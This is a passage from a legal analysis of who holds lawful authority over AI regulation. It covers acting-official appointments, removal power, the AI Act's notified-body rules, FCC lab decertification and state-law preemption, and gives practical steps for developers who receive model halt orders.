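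The courts' reading, that only someone who was first assistant when the vacancy arose may serve under the default rule, fits the statute better than the government's. If officials could make anyone first assistant after the vacancy, they would hardly need the other two routes, which have conditions about Senate confirmation and 90 days' service. The government still has some good arguments. Its petition to the Supreme Court, in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, quotes the default rule that "the first assistant" shall serve, which sets no deadline for becoming first assistant. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the Solicitor General told the justices that administrations of both parties had relied on naming first assistants after a vacancy for 25 years. Law&Crime's *DOJ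 implores federal court to let Alina Habba remain in charge* quotes the department's argument in Habba's case that the stricter reading "would hobble Presidential transitions". That worry is reasonable, because deputies often leave when a President does.

The government also argued that, even if Habba was not acting US attorney, the Attorney General could delegate all of the office's non-exclusive powers to her. The appeals court replied that this would let her run the office indefinitely without a Senate vote. The petition to the Supreme Court includes this question, and the justices were due to consider the petition and the Nevada case together on 4 December 2026. A ruling on delegation would affect every federal agency with a vacancy at the top.

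For several hours on 11 February 2026, two people claimed to be the US attorney in Albany. The judges there swore in Donald Kinsella, a former head of the office's criminal division, and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche dismissed him the same day in a post on X, according to Law&Crime's *DOJ flips out as judges invoke own authority to replace Trump loyalist*. A statute lets the President remove US attorneys, so Blanche's post could remove Kinsella only if it conveyed Trump's own decision. Blanche did not make clear whether it did. He wrote that the President picks US attorneys, then told Kinsella he was fired.

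What happened to these prosecutors' work depended mostly on how much of it they had done themselves:

- Lindsey Halligan, in Virginia, went before the grand jury alone and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictments of James and the former FBI director James Comey, as the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* explains. The judge dismissed both.
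- Sarcone directed the subpoenas to James's office, and a judge cancelled them.
- Career prosecutors ran the New Jersey cases under Habba's supervision, so the courts let those cases continue, according to the ABA Journal.
- Ryan Ellison, in New Mexico, lost the title of acting US attorney but could go on supervising the office as first assistant, according to Law&Crime's *DOJ botches own 'invalid' top prosecutor's name*.

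A halt order that rests on one person's signature looks most like Halligan's indictments.

### Whether the previous holder lawfully left

A successor cannot fill an office that its last holder still legally holds. For 90 years the leading case on limits to removal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the FTC, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds listed in the statute. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could limit removal in this way because the Court saw the FTC's work as closer to legislating and judging than to executing the law. Congress gave many other commissions similar protection.

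*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) limited Congress's freedom to protect officials from removal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of listed companies. The SEC could remove its members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection together left the President with too little control. It struck down the Board members' protection but allowed the Board to keep operating. Congress had set up the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes and that its members were officers. Calling a similar overseer of AI auditors private would therefore not exempt it from the Appointments Clause.

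Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not allege misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who can answer for its use only if he can dismiss the people who exercise it. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal, and that the framers' generation disagreed about removal far more than the majority admitted.

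Under this ruling, executive power includes making rules that bind private parties, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf. If an AI commission can order companies to halt models, Congress therefore almost certainly cannot stop the President from dismissing its members at will. Congress could still slow a President down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A quorum rule would let the Senate stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm members, and a supermajority rule would give the minority party's members a veto. Both rules would also make it harder to halt a dangerous model quickly.

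The Court did not decide whether some officials are protected from removal. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's history. A new AI agency has no such history to rely on. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. It is also unclear whether the President may directly dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head appointed.

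So a company will now rarely defeat a commissioner's order by arguing that the President wrongly dismissed the previous commissioner. The argument is stronger when someone other than the President dismissed the official. On 8 May 2025 Trump removed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and later named Blanche, who was also Deputy Attorney General at the time, as acting Librarian. Two days after Hayden's removal, Blanche dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, and installed Paul Perkins. Only the Librarian can appoint or remove the head of that office. Perlmutter argued that the Vacancies Act covers executive agencies and not the Library, so Blanche was never acting Librarian and her dismissal had no effect, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*.

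Judge Kelly, who had also heard the consumer bureau case, twice refused to reinstate Perlmutter because a temporary loss of office was not irreparable harm. An appeals court disagreed in September 2025 and barred the government from interfering with her work. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to suspend that order but stressed that this was "not a ruling on the merits" (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026). Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, thinks the Vacancies Act point is her best argument, since more of her office's work is likely to count as executive under *Slaughter*. He also notes that winning may not keep her in the job for long, because a new Senate-confirmed Librarian could dismiss her the same day.

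### Which old acts survive

An official may sign hundreds of documents before anyone notices a defect in the appointment. Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts have long upheld the acts of someone who openly held an office, even if the appointment later proved faulty, because the public had to be able to rely on those acts. But in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine does not apply if the office itself was never lawfully created. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), it refused to use the doctrine against a man who had objected to his judges' appointment while his case was still open, so the doctrine now mainly blocks challenges raised late.

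When an official's authority to sign is in doubt, the government usually tries to repair the defect by ratifying the decision. The person who ratifies must have the power to take the decision, and courts look for real reconsideration rather than a signature on a list. Attorney General William Barr ratified a ban on bump stocks (devices that make rifles fire faster) that an acting Attorney General of disputed status had signed, and an appeals court accepted this as a cure in *Guedes v. ATF* (2019). The judge in Halligan's case rejected a similar move. If later approval were enough, she wrote, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" before a grand jury, as the ABA Journal quotes her. Attorney General Bondi called the defect at most a "paperwork mistake" that had been "cured several times over", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments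 of Comey, James*. The rulings can be reconciled because Barr could consider the whole bump-stock rule afresh, but nobody could go back and present Halligan's evidence to the grand jury with proper authority.

An order usually stands if its only defect is that the official who signed it was unlawfully protected from dismissal. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged an agreement that had sent more than $100 billion of the companies' money to the Treasury. The Supreme Court agreed that the law unconstitutionally protected the head of the companies' regulator from dismissal. But the regulator's directors had held office validly, so their acts were not void. The shareholders had to show that the protection itself had harmed them, for example because a President had wanted to dismiss the director and could not. A company fined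 by the FTC before *Slaughter* would also have to show that kind of harm.

| Defect | Effect on an order | How officials can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong authority appointed the signer | A court will usually set it aside if the recipient objects in time | A properly appointed official decides afresh; ratification sometimes works |
| Acting official outside the Vacancies Act, duty exclusive to the office | No force or effect | The agency head issues a new order; nobody can ratify the old one |
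| Acting official outside the Vacancies Act, duty not exclusive | Depends on whether the signer had another source of power, such as a delegation | Often by ratification |
| Board without a quorum | A court will usually set it aside | A full board votes again |
| Signer validly in office but with unconstitutional protection from dismissal | Stands unless the protection caused the harm | Nothing to repair in most cases |

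### Worked example: the acting director's shutdown order

In this hypothetical example, Congress has passed the July 2026 draft of H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. CISA's director resigns on 1 March 2027, and the deputy becomes acting director that day. The President nominates nobody. On 15 October the acting director signs an order to shut down a frontier model.

If 1 March is day one, day 210 is Sunday 26 September, and 15 October is day 229. Under the Vacancies Act, if the deadline falls when the Senate is not in session, the period runs to the second day on which the Senate next sits and receives nominations. If the Senate met on that Monday and Tuesday, the acting director's time ended on 28 September. The order would be in time only if the Senate did not sit again until about 14 October. A nomination sent to the Senate on 14 October would also have solved the problem, because the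 deputy could then have acted again, unless the deputy was the nominee and had not been deputy long enough before the vacancy.

If only the director can issue shutdown orders, this one has no force or effect. But the duty is probably not exclusive, so the clause that makes acts void probably does not apply. The company would point out that the bill has the Secretary of Homeland Security act "through" the director, but the government has the better argument because the bill leaves the decision to the Secretary, as a report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu confirms. The bill would also amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. That Act already vests the functions of all the department's officers in the Secretary, who can generally delegate them.

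This does not make the order valid. After 28 September the title of acting director gave the deputy no power, so the government would need to show another source of authority, such as a written delegation from the Secretary to the deputy director. A delegation limited to emergency orders would probably be enough for the order to stand, since it would be much narrower than the transfer of a whole office that the court rejected in Habba's case. If there was no delegation, the deputy had no authority to sign, and the Secretary would have to try to ratify the order. The Ninth Circuit's immigration-bond ruling supports ratification for a non-exclusive duty, but it does not bind the appeals court in Washington, where H.R. 9917 sends challenges.

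The Secretary can issue the order instead on either reading. If the duty is the Secretary's own, the bill gives the power directly. If it belongs to the director alone, the Vacancies Act lets the head of the department perform it while the office is vacant. The safest course is for the Secretary to personally determine that an incident occurred, hold the consultations the bill requires, and then issue a new order with a new date. A note approving the deputy's order would fail if a court found that the duty belongs to the director alone.

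If the Secretary signs the new order on 20 October and the company has kept its model running until then, the validity of the deputy's order would determine whether the company could owe penalties for the five days from 15 October. At the bill's maximum of $20 million a day, those penalties could reach $100 million.

The company should also check the Secretary's position. If the Secretary is also only acting, the Homeland Security Act's separate succession rules apply, and the company needs the department's succession list for the exact kind of vacancy that occurred, which was the list Nielsen failed to change.

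## What happens to certificates and orders when a body loses its authority

When a body loses its authority, the certificates and halt orders it issued while it had that authority normally stay valid. But a court may rule that the body never had the authority. A certificate that depends on the certifier to keep checking the product also cannot stay valid for long after the certifier stops checking.

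| How authority ends | What usually happens to past acts |
|---|---|
| Suspension of a designation | Existing certificates continue on conditions, but the body issues no new ones |
| Withdrawal of a designation | Certificates continue, sometimes only for a limited time |
| Repeal of the law or order | Duties under it end, but completed acts and penalties already incurred often survive |
| Expiry | Earlier work stands, and the body needs a renewal to do more |
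| Preemption by federal law | The state cannot enforce its law, but private contracts and reports remain |
| Abolition or renaming | Orders and agreements continue if a successor takes them over |
| Court judgment | The court sets aside the challenged act, but other people's closed cases usually stay closed |

### Repeals, lapses and judgments

Under section 109 of title 1 of the US Code, repealing a federal statute does not cancel penalties that people have already incurred, unless the repealing act expressly does so. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and then repealed it, a company that had defied a shutdown order could still owe the fine. The rule does not cover duties that rest only on an executive order.

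The export regulations behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic survived the lapse of their original statute, the Export Administration Act, in 1994 and again, after a short revival, in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. When Congress replaced the old Act in 2018, it included a savings clause, which keeps earlier rules, orders and licences in effect until an official changes them. A company that thinks an order has lapsed with its statute should first check for a savings clause.

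A body can also keep its powers but be unable to use them. When the federal government shut down in October 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new electronic devices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025). A law that required official approval for every frontier model would have the same weakness.

A court judgment mainly helps the parties that sued. In the 1980s the European Commission fined a group of wood-pulp producers for price-fixing. Some of them sued and got most of the decision annulled, and several Swedish producers that had paid without suing then asked for refunds. In *Commission v AssiDomän Kraft* (1999), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission did not have to reopen their cases. A developer that pays a fine under the AI Act without suing may therefore not get its money back if another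 developer wins in court.

### Suspending or terminating a Californian IVO

SB 813 leaves California's Government Operations Agency to write the procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, those procedures must allow the agency to consider:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
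- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these ends a designation automatically. The statute sets no notice period, does not require anyone to tell the IVO's clients, and has no rule for audits completed before a termination. The agency could fill these gaps through its procedures.

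Without such a rule, old audits probably remain usable as evidence in a lawsuit, because that does not depend on whether the auditor is still an IVO. The weight a court gives an audit would depend on why the agency ended the designation. An audit would be nearly worthless if the IVO had falsified reports, but its findings might still be sound if the reason was a conflict of interest that arose two years after the audit. A developer whose auditor loses its designation should ask why the designation ended and when the problem began.

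### When a notified body loses its EU status

The AI Act has much fuller rules for notified bodies, in Articles 36 and 37. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left both unchanged, since the adopted text amends nothing between Articles 30 and 40.

The notifying authority, which designated the body, must investigate if it has good reason to think the body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties. It must explain its objections and let the body reply. If it confirms the problem, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The authority must then assess the effect on the body's certificates and make the body suspend or withdraw any that it "unduly issued". The Act does not define that phrase, but a certificate issued without the necessary tests would be an obvious example.

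Other certificates remain valid through a suspension or restriction if the authority does one of two things. It can confirm within one month that the affected certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for fixing the problem. Or it can confirm that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension, and state whether the body can still monitor its existing ones. If the body can't, the provider has three months to confirm that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

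*Article 36*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets stricter rules for withdrawal. Certificates last nine more months only if the authorities in the provider's own country confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility and finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. A body that plans to close voluntarily must give a year's notice. Its certificates can also last nine months if another body takes them on, but the new body must complete a full assessment within those nine months.

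Article 37 covers cases where a national authority fails to act. The Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds that the body falls short, it asks the member state to correct the problem. If the state does not, the Commission may itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. A developer or customer can send the Commission evidence but has no right under the article to demand a particular result.

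### Worked example: a withdrawal on 1 March 2028

In this hypothetical example, a German notified body has certified a face-recognition system that a French company built on a frontier model. The system needs the certificate from 2 December 2027, when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of these rules the most consequential change in the Omnibus. The German authority withdraws the body's designation on 1 March 2028 because the body no longer has enough qualified staff.

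| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2028 | The notified body has told the French company. The ten days end on a Saturday, so EU rules on time limits move the deadline to Monday |
| 1 June 2028 | The German authority has reported on the affected certificates, if it announced the withdrawal on 1 March |
| 1 December 2028 | The nine months of continued validity end |
| 1 March 2029 | The replacement body has finished its assessment |

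The French company needs its own country's authority to confirm that there is no risk, and a replacement body to confirm that it will take over. Article 36 sets no deadline for either confirmation. If both arrive on 20 April, it is unclear from the article whether the certificate was valid during the previous seven weeks. The safe course is to get both before selling any more copies of the system.

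The certificate's extra validity also ends three months before the replacement body's deadline. The French authority can fill this gap by extending the certificate "for additional periods of three months, which shall not exceed 12 months in total", in the wording Osborne Clarke reproduces. This probably means up to 12 months of extensions on top of the first nine, which would run to 1 December 2029. If the limit included those nine months, only one extension would fit, and the plural "periods" would make little sense. But a cautious company would plan for 1 March 2029, the latest date that both readings allow.

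The nine months do not protect an unduly issued certificate. They also do not appear to extend one that was about to expire, since certificates for biometric systems can last at most four years before a reassessment. An American provider with no registered office in the EU would face another problem, because Article 36 relies on the authority where the provider has its "registered place of business" and includes no substitute.

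### British notified bodies after Brexit

All British notified bodies lost their EU status on 31 December 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. Their competence had not changed, but manufacturers could no longer use their certificates to put new goods on the EU market, and there was no nine-month grace period. Goods already on the market could stay there. The withdrawal agreement applied this rule to each individual item, so a manufacturer could lawfully sell its existing EU stock but need a new certificate for identical goods that left the factory in January.

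Manufacturers used the 11-month transition to transfer their files to bodies in the 27 remaining EU countries. Some certifiers moved the work within their own group. BSI, one of the largest, had been notified body 0086 in Britain and continued as number 2797 in the Netherlands. Britain turned its former notified bodies into "approved bodies" for its own market and kept accepting EU certificates, at first temporarily and later without a time limit for many products.

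The British case is the closest precedent for an AI certifier outside the EU. Article 39 of the AI Act lets such a certifier act as a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The certifier could lose that status if the two sides ended the agreement, even if its work was excellent.

### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

Each new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees issue many of these certificates on its behalf. In November 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, the FAA took back this work for all new aircraft of that type. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects. On 29 September 2025 it returned part of the work to Boeing, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

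When the FAA took back Boeing's power to issue certificates, it did not cancel the ones Boeing had already issued. It had grounded the roughly 390 MAX aircraft then in service eight months earlier, under a separate emergency order. It lifted that order in November 2020, almost five years before Boeing regained any of its certifying role. A regulator can therefore decide separately whether a certifier is trustworthy and whether the products it has approved are safe.

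The FAA could do this because it had inspectors who could take over. The federal centre that tests frontier models has a small budget, so it would struggle to replace a large private evaluator at short notice.

### The FCC and its test laboratories

Private laboratories test electronic devices for the FCC, which must approve most devices before anyone sells them in the United States. In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories that the Chinese government or certain other "prohibited entities" own or control. In September it announced proceedings to decertify seven of them. The recognition of four others had already expired, according to the FCC. The notices to the seven only opened the process, although some news reports described them as already decertified. Six laboratories replied, and five asked the FCC to reconsider.

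In February 2026 the FCC withdrew recognition from four test laboratories (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’*, 2026). One of them, Telecommunication Technology Labs, lost only about five months of recognition, because its recognition was due to expire on 23 July 2026. By 30 April the agency had withdrawn or refused recognition in 23 cases (FCC, 2026).

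In its latest reported withdrawal, the FCC removed a Shenzhen laboratory of the Swiss testing company SGS from its device testing program, effective 13 November 2026. A Chinese state-owned company held 15% of the venture, and the FCC requires such stakes to be below 10%. The laboratory argued that SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its general manager, but D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, reports that this made no difference. A fixed ownership limit is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it can remove a laboratory whose results nobody has questioned. That is a good reason to keep accepting the laboratory's earlier results, and the FCC rejects only tests performed after 13 November.

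Dishonest testing is different because it casts doubt on past results. In June 2026 the FCC opened proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently copied and pasted test reports (FCC, 2026). If the agency proves this, it would have good reason to re-examine devices approved based on those reports.

In October 2026 the FCC voted to stop recognising any laboratories in mainland China, and in other places without a reciprocal agreement with the United States, from 1 December 2028. Devices tested and authorised before that date stay authorised without retesting, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026). Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). The FCC could therefore hardly have revoked existing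 authorisations or required retesting without disrupting the market.

The two-year transition may still be too short. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) warns that many laboratories may not bother to renew their recognition, which lasts up to two years, so capacity could shrink well before the deadline. Qualified AI evaluators are also scarce, so if a regulator removed one, its clients might not find a replacement within the nine months the AI Act allows.

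### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This ended the order's reporting duty for developers but did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump issued a second order directing officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

A regulation would have been harder to remove. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one requiring developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter, but never adopted a final version. If it had, the duty to report would have rested on the regulation and the Defense Production Act as well as on Biden's order. To repeal the regulation, Commerce would normally have had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons.

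The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up as one of the department's own units. In June 2025 Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness. The Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and both companies described continuing work with the renamed Center in September 2025. A new name does not end an agreement if the same department remains the party to it. The Institute's published test reports were never legally binding, so the change did not affect their legal status.

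### The attempt to displace state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. He wanted developers to have "a central source of approval" and no need to satisfy 50 states, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. The order gives several agencies tasks:

- The Attorney General sets up a task force to sue states.
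- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and links some federal broadband money to a state's regulation of AI.
- The FCC considers a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- The President's AI adviser drafts legislation for Congress.

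The order does not itself override any state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order can do so only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President the power to make the rule. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress has expressly barred the states from regulating airline prices and routes. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. A developer must therefore keep obeying a state AI law until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it, or the state changes it.

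A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress gave it. In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency could not impose this general ban in a field where it had said it lacked the power to regulate. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to explain which statute lets it regulate AI models. The FTC's instructions are narrower and concern laws that change what a model tells its users, which an audit requirement does not do.

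On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force, which is separate from the AI enforcement task force it announced in November. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told MS NOW that the President has no free-standing authority to challenge such laws without action by Congress (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*). The federal government can sue a state whose law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, as it did successfully over much of Arizona's immigration law in 2012. But Weiser is right that a conflict with White House policy is not a legal ground.

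One ground on which the task force can challenge state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. It can argue this without an act of Congress, but the Supreme Court weakened the argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California and Illinois could similarly argue that their AI laws regulate companies doing business within their borders. A free-speech challenge may be stronger against laws that force companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation.

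The first major test case concerned a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The AI company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined xAI's side, relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than preemption. Colorado then repealed the law. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out the law. Even a ruling in the xAI case would not have settled whether federal law displaces state audit requirements.

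Congress could settle the matter but has found it difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting some state AI laws in exchange for support for child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). That month two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

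Some officials have pushed in the other direction. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to block federal money for carrying out the December order. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

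### What preemption would do to state auditors

A successful preemption claim would stop a state from enforcing the provisions that conflict with federal law. It would not dissolve the audit firms or erase their findings. The effects would differ between states.

If federal law overrode Illinois's audit requirement, large developers there would no longer have to hire an auditor, and auditors would lose their statutory right to see developers' materials. Contracts already signed might continue, but they could give very little access to an auditor that had relied on the statute for it. Reports already published would remain public. The state could probably not collect penalties for audits that a developer skipped while the override was in force.

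California has less to lose, because its IVO scheme is voluntary. The state would argue that recognising auditors does not "target" the development of models, and would have a good chance of winning. If it lost, the agency could no longer designate IVOs, and firms would have to stop advertising themselves as IVOs. The firms' reports could still help a developer in court, since judges can consider a good private audit without SB 813.

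Preemption also leaves the state law unrepealed. Suppose Congress passed the draft House bill and its three-year ban began on 1 March 2027. Illinois's audit duty, due to start on 1 January 2028, could not take effect in practice until March 2030. Unless Illinois had repealed it or Congress had extended the ban, the duty would then apply without a new vote, and developers would need auditors at once.

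The scope of a court victory depends on who sued. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts can generally protect only the parties before them, so a developer that successfully challenged the Illinois law might be exempt while its competitors remained subject to it. A suit by the Justice Department could produce a broader order, because the federal government would be asking the court to stop Illinois from enforcing the law against anyone.

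## Deciding what to do while authority is in dispute

A developer that receives a halt order usually has to act before a court can decide whether the order is valid. The developer needs a procedure that keeps its legal options open and limits the damage if it is wrong about the law or the model.

### The first 48 hours

1. Check that the order is genuine. Call the agency on a number from its own website, not from the letter, and ask the signer's office to confirm the text. A forged halt order would be a cheap way to take a competitor offline. This check should take an hour, not a day.
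2. Identify the claimed power. Ask in writing for the section of the statute, the models and users covered, the evidence, and the basis of the signer's authority.
3. Preserve the model weights and the evidence.
4. Decide whether to obey in full, in part or not at all.
5. Ask the agency to reconsider and to suspend the order meanwhile, and prepare to ask a court.
6. Tell users what will stop, when, and what they can use instead.

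Failing to check an order's legal basis can be expensive. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a post telling military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic but cited no statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that this prohibition had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer answered "I don't know". By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and three deals worth over $180 million in total had collapsed. The President's ban and the formal designation also contributed to those losses, but a contractor that had asked for the legal basis of the post could have kept Claude for its other work.

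The company should preserve its records before the shutdown, because some logs disappear when servers stop. It needs a sealed copy of the weights, safety filters and settings, and it should suspend routine deletion of relevant messages. It should also consider where to store the copy, because sending the weights to a backup server abroad could violate an export order.

At the fourth step, the company usually complies under protest, which means it obeys the order but states in writing that it disputes the order and reserves the right to challenge it. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), a drug company kept paying patent royalties under protest, and the Supreme Court let it sue anyway. Without a written protest, officials might later describe the shutdown as voluntary.

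Obeying only part of an order makes sense if that part has a clear legal basis and the company can separate it from the rest. In June 2026 Anthropic could have kept the weights away from foreigners and continued to serve ordinary users, but it would have risked criminal penalties if its reading of the word "release" was wrong. It is safer to propose partial compliance to the agency and obey the whole order until officials answer.

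Refusing a halt order outright is defensible if the order is forged or the sender plainly has no power over the company. Continuing to serve a few users may also be defensible if stopping would endanger lives, as in a hospital with no backup. Even then, the company should first ask for an exemption for those users or move them to an earlier model.

### Disobeying a court and disobeying an agency

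In the United States, a company that thinks a court order is unlawful must generally obey it while it appeals. In April 1963 an Alabama court barred Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders from marching in Birmingham without a permit. They marched, and in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) the Supreme Court upheld their convictions for contempt without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional. Two years later the Court reversed a separate conviction of one of those leaders, Fred Shuttlesworth, for violating the permit law, because that law gave officials too much discretion. The exceptions to the duty to obey, such as for an order from a court with no jurisdiction, are narrow.

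A company that disobeys an agency's order can normally argue, when the agency seeks a penalty, that the order was invalid, but Congress can remove this defence. During the Second World War, sellers who objected to a price limit had to use a special procedure with a 60-day deadline. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had not used it. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that a defendant in a civil enforcement case may dispute an agency's reading of the law unless Congress has expressly ruled this out.

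The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sets a 60-day deadline for challenging a halt order in court but does not expressly bar later defences. A company that missed the deadline could therefore rely on *McLaughlin* to contest the order later. The government would reply that *McLaughlin* concerned a general ruling, whereas a halt order goes to one company that knows its deadline. Because the company could lose that argument, it would be unwise to let the deadline pass and rely on *McLaughlin*.

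### Asking an American court for a pause

A challenger can ask for a stay or for a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce the order until the case ends. The Supreme Court set out the usual tests in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) for stays and *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) for injunctions. Under both, judges ask four questions:

- Is the challenger likely to win?
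- Will it suffer irreparable harm without relief?
- How would relief affect the other side?
- What does the public interest require?

When the other side is the government, courts treat the last two as one question.

Courts do not normally treat lost revenue as irreparable harm, because they can award damages later. But companies can rarely recover such losses from the federal government. Both courts that heard Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon's supply chain designations accepted that it faced some irreparable harm. A developer with a halted model should therefore usually be able to show irreparable harm, the second question, and the outcome will depend on the others.

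The two courts reached opposite results in the spring of 2026, partly because the relief at issue made different demands on the military. The appeals court in Washington refused a stay without deciding whether Anthropic was likely to win, mainly because a stay would have made the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier. The Californian judge's injunction left the military free to stop using Claude, so she found that it would do the government little harm. The law firm Jones Walker adds that courts apply the stay test strictly when a stay would halt an agency's final decision. A developer should therefore ask for the narrowest relief it can accept. A judge is more likely to let it serve existing customers with the disputed function switched off than to restore the whole model.

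Speed is a greater difficulty. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The judge in California granted an injunction after 17 days but put it on hold for a week so that the government could appeal, so it took effect after 24 days. The court in Washington took 30 days to refuse the stay. At that pace, neither procedure would have restored Fable 5 before its 18-day suspension ended. A court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. Anthropic requested one in California, but the judge preferred to hear more evidence first.

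Before asking an appeals court for a stay, a company must ordinarily ask the agency for one. It can put that request in the same letter as its request for reconsideration. H.R. 9917 has no clause on court stays, but since *Scripps-Howard Radio v. FCC* (1942) courts have assumed they can grant them unless Congress has removed that power.

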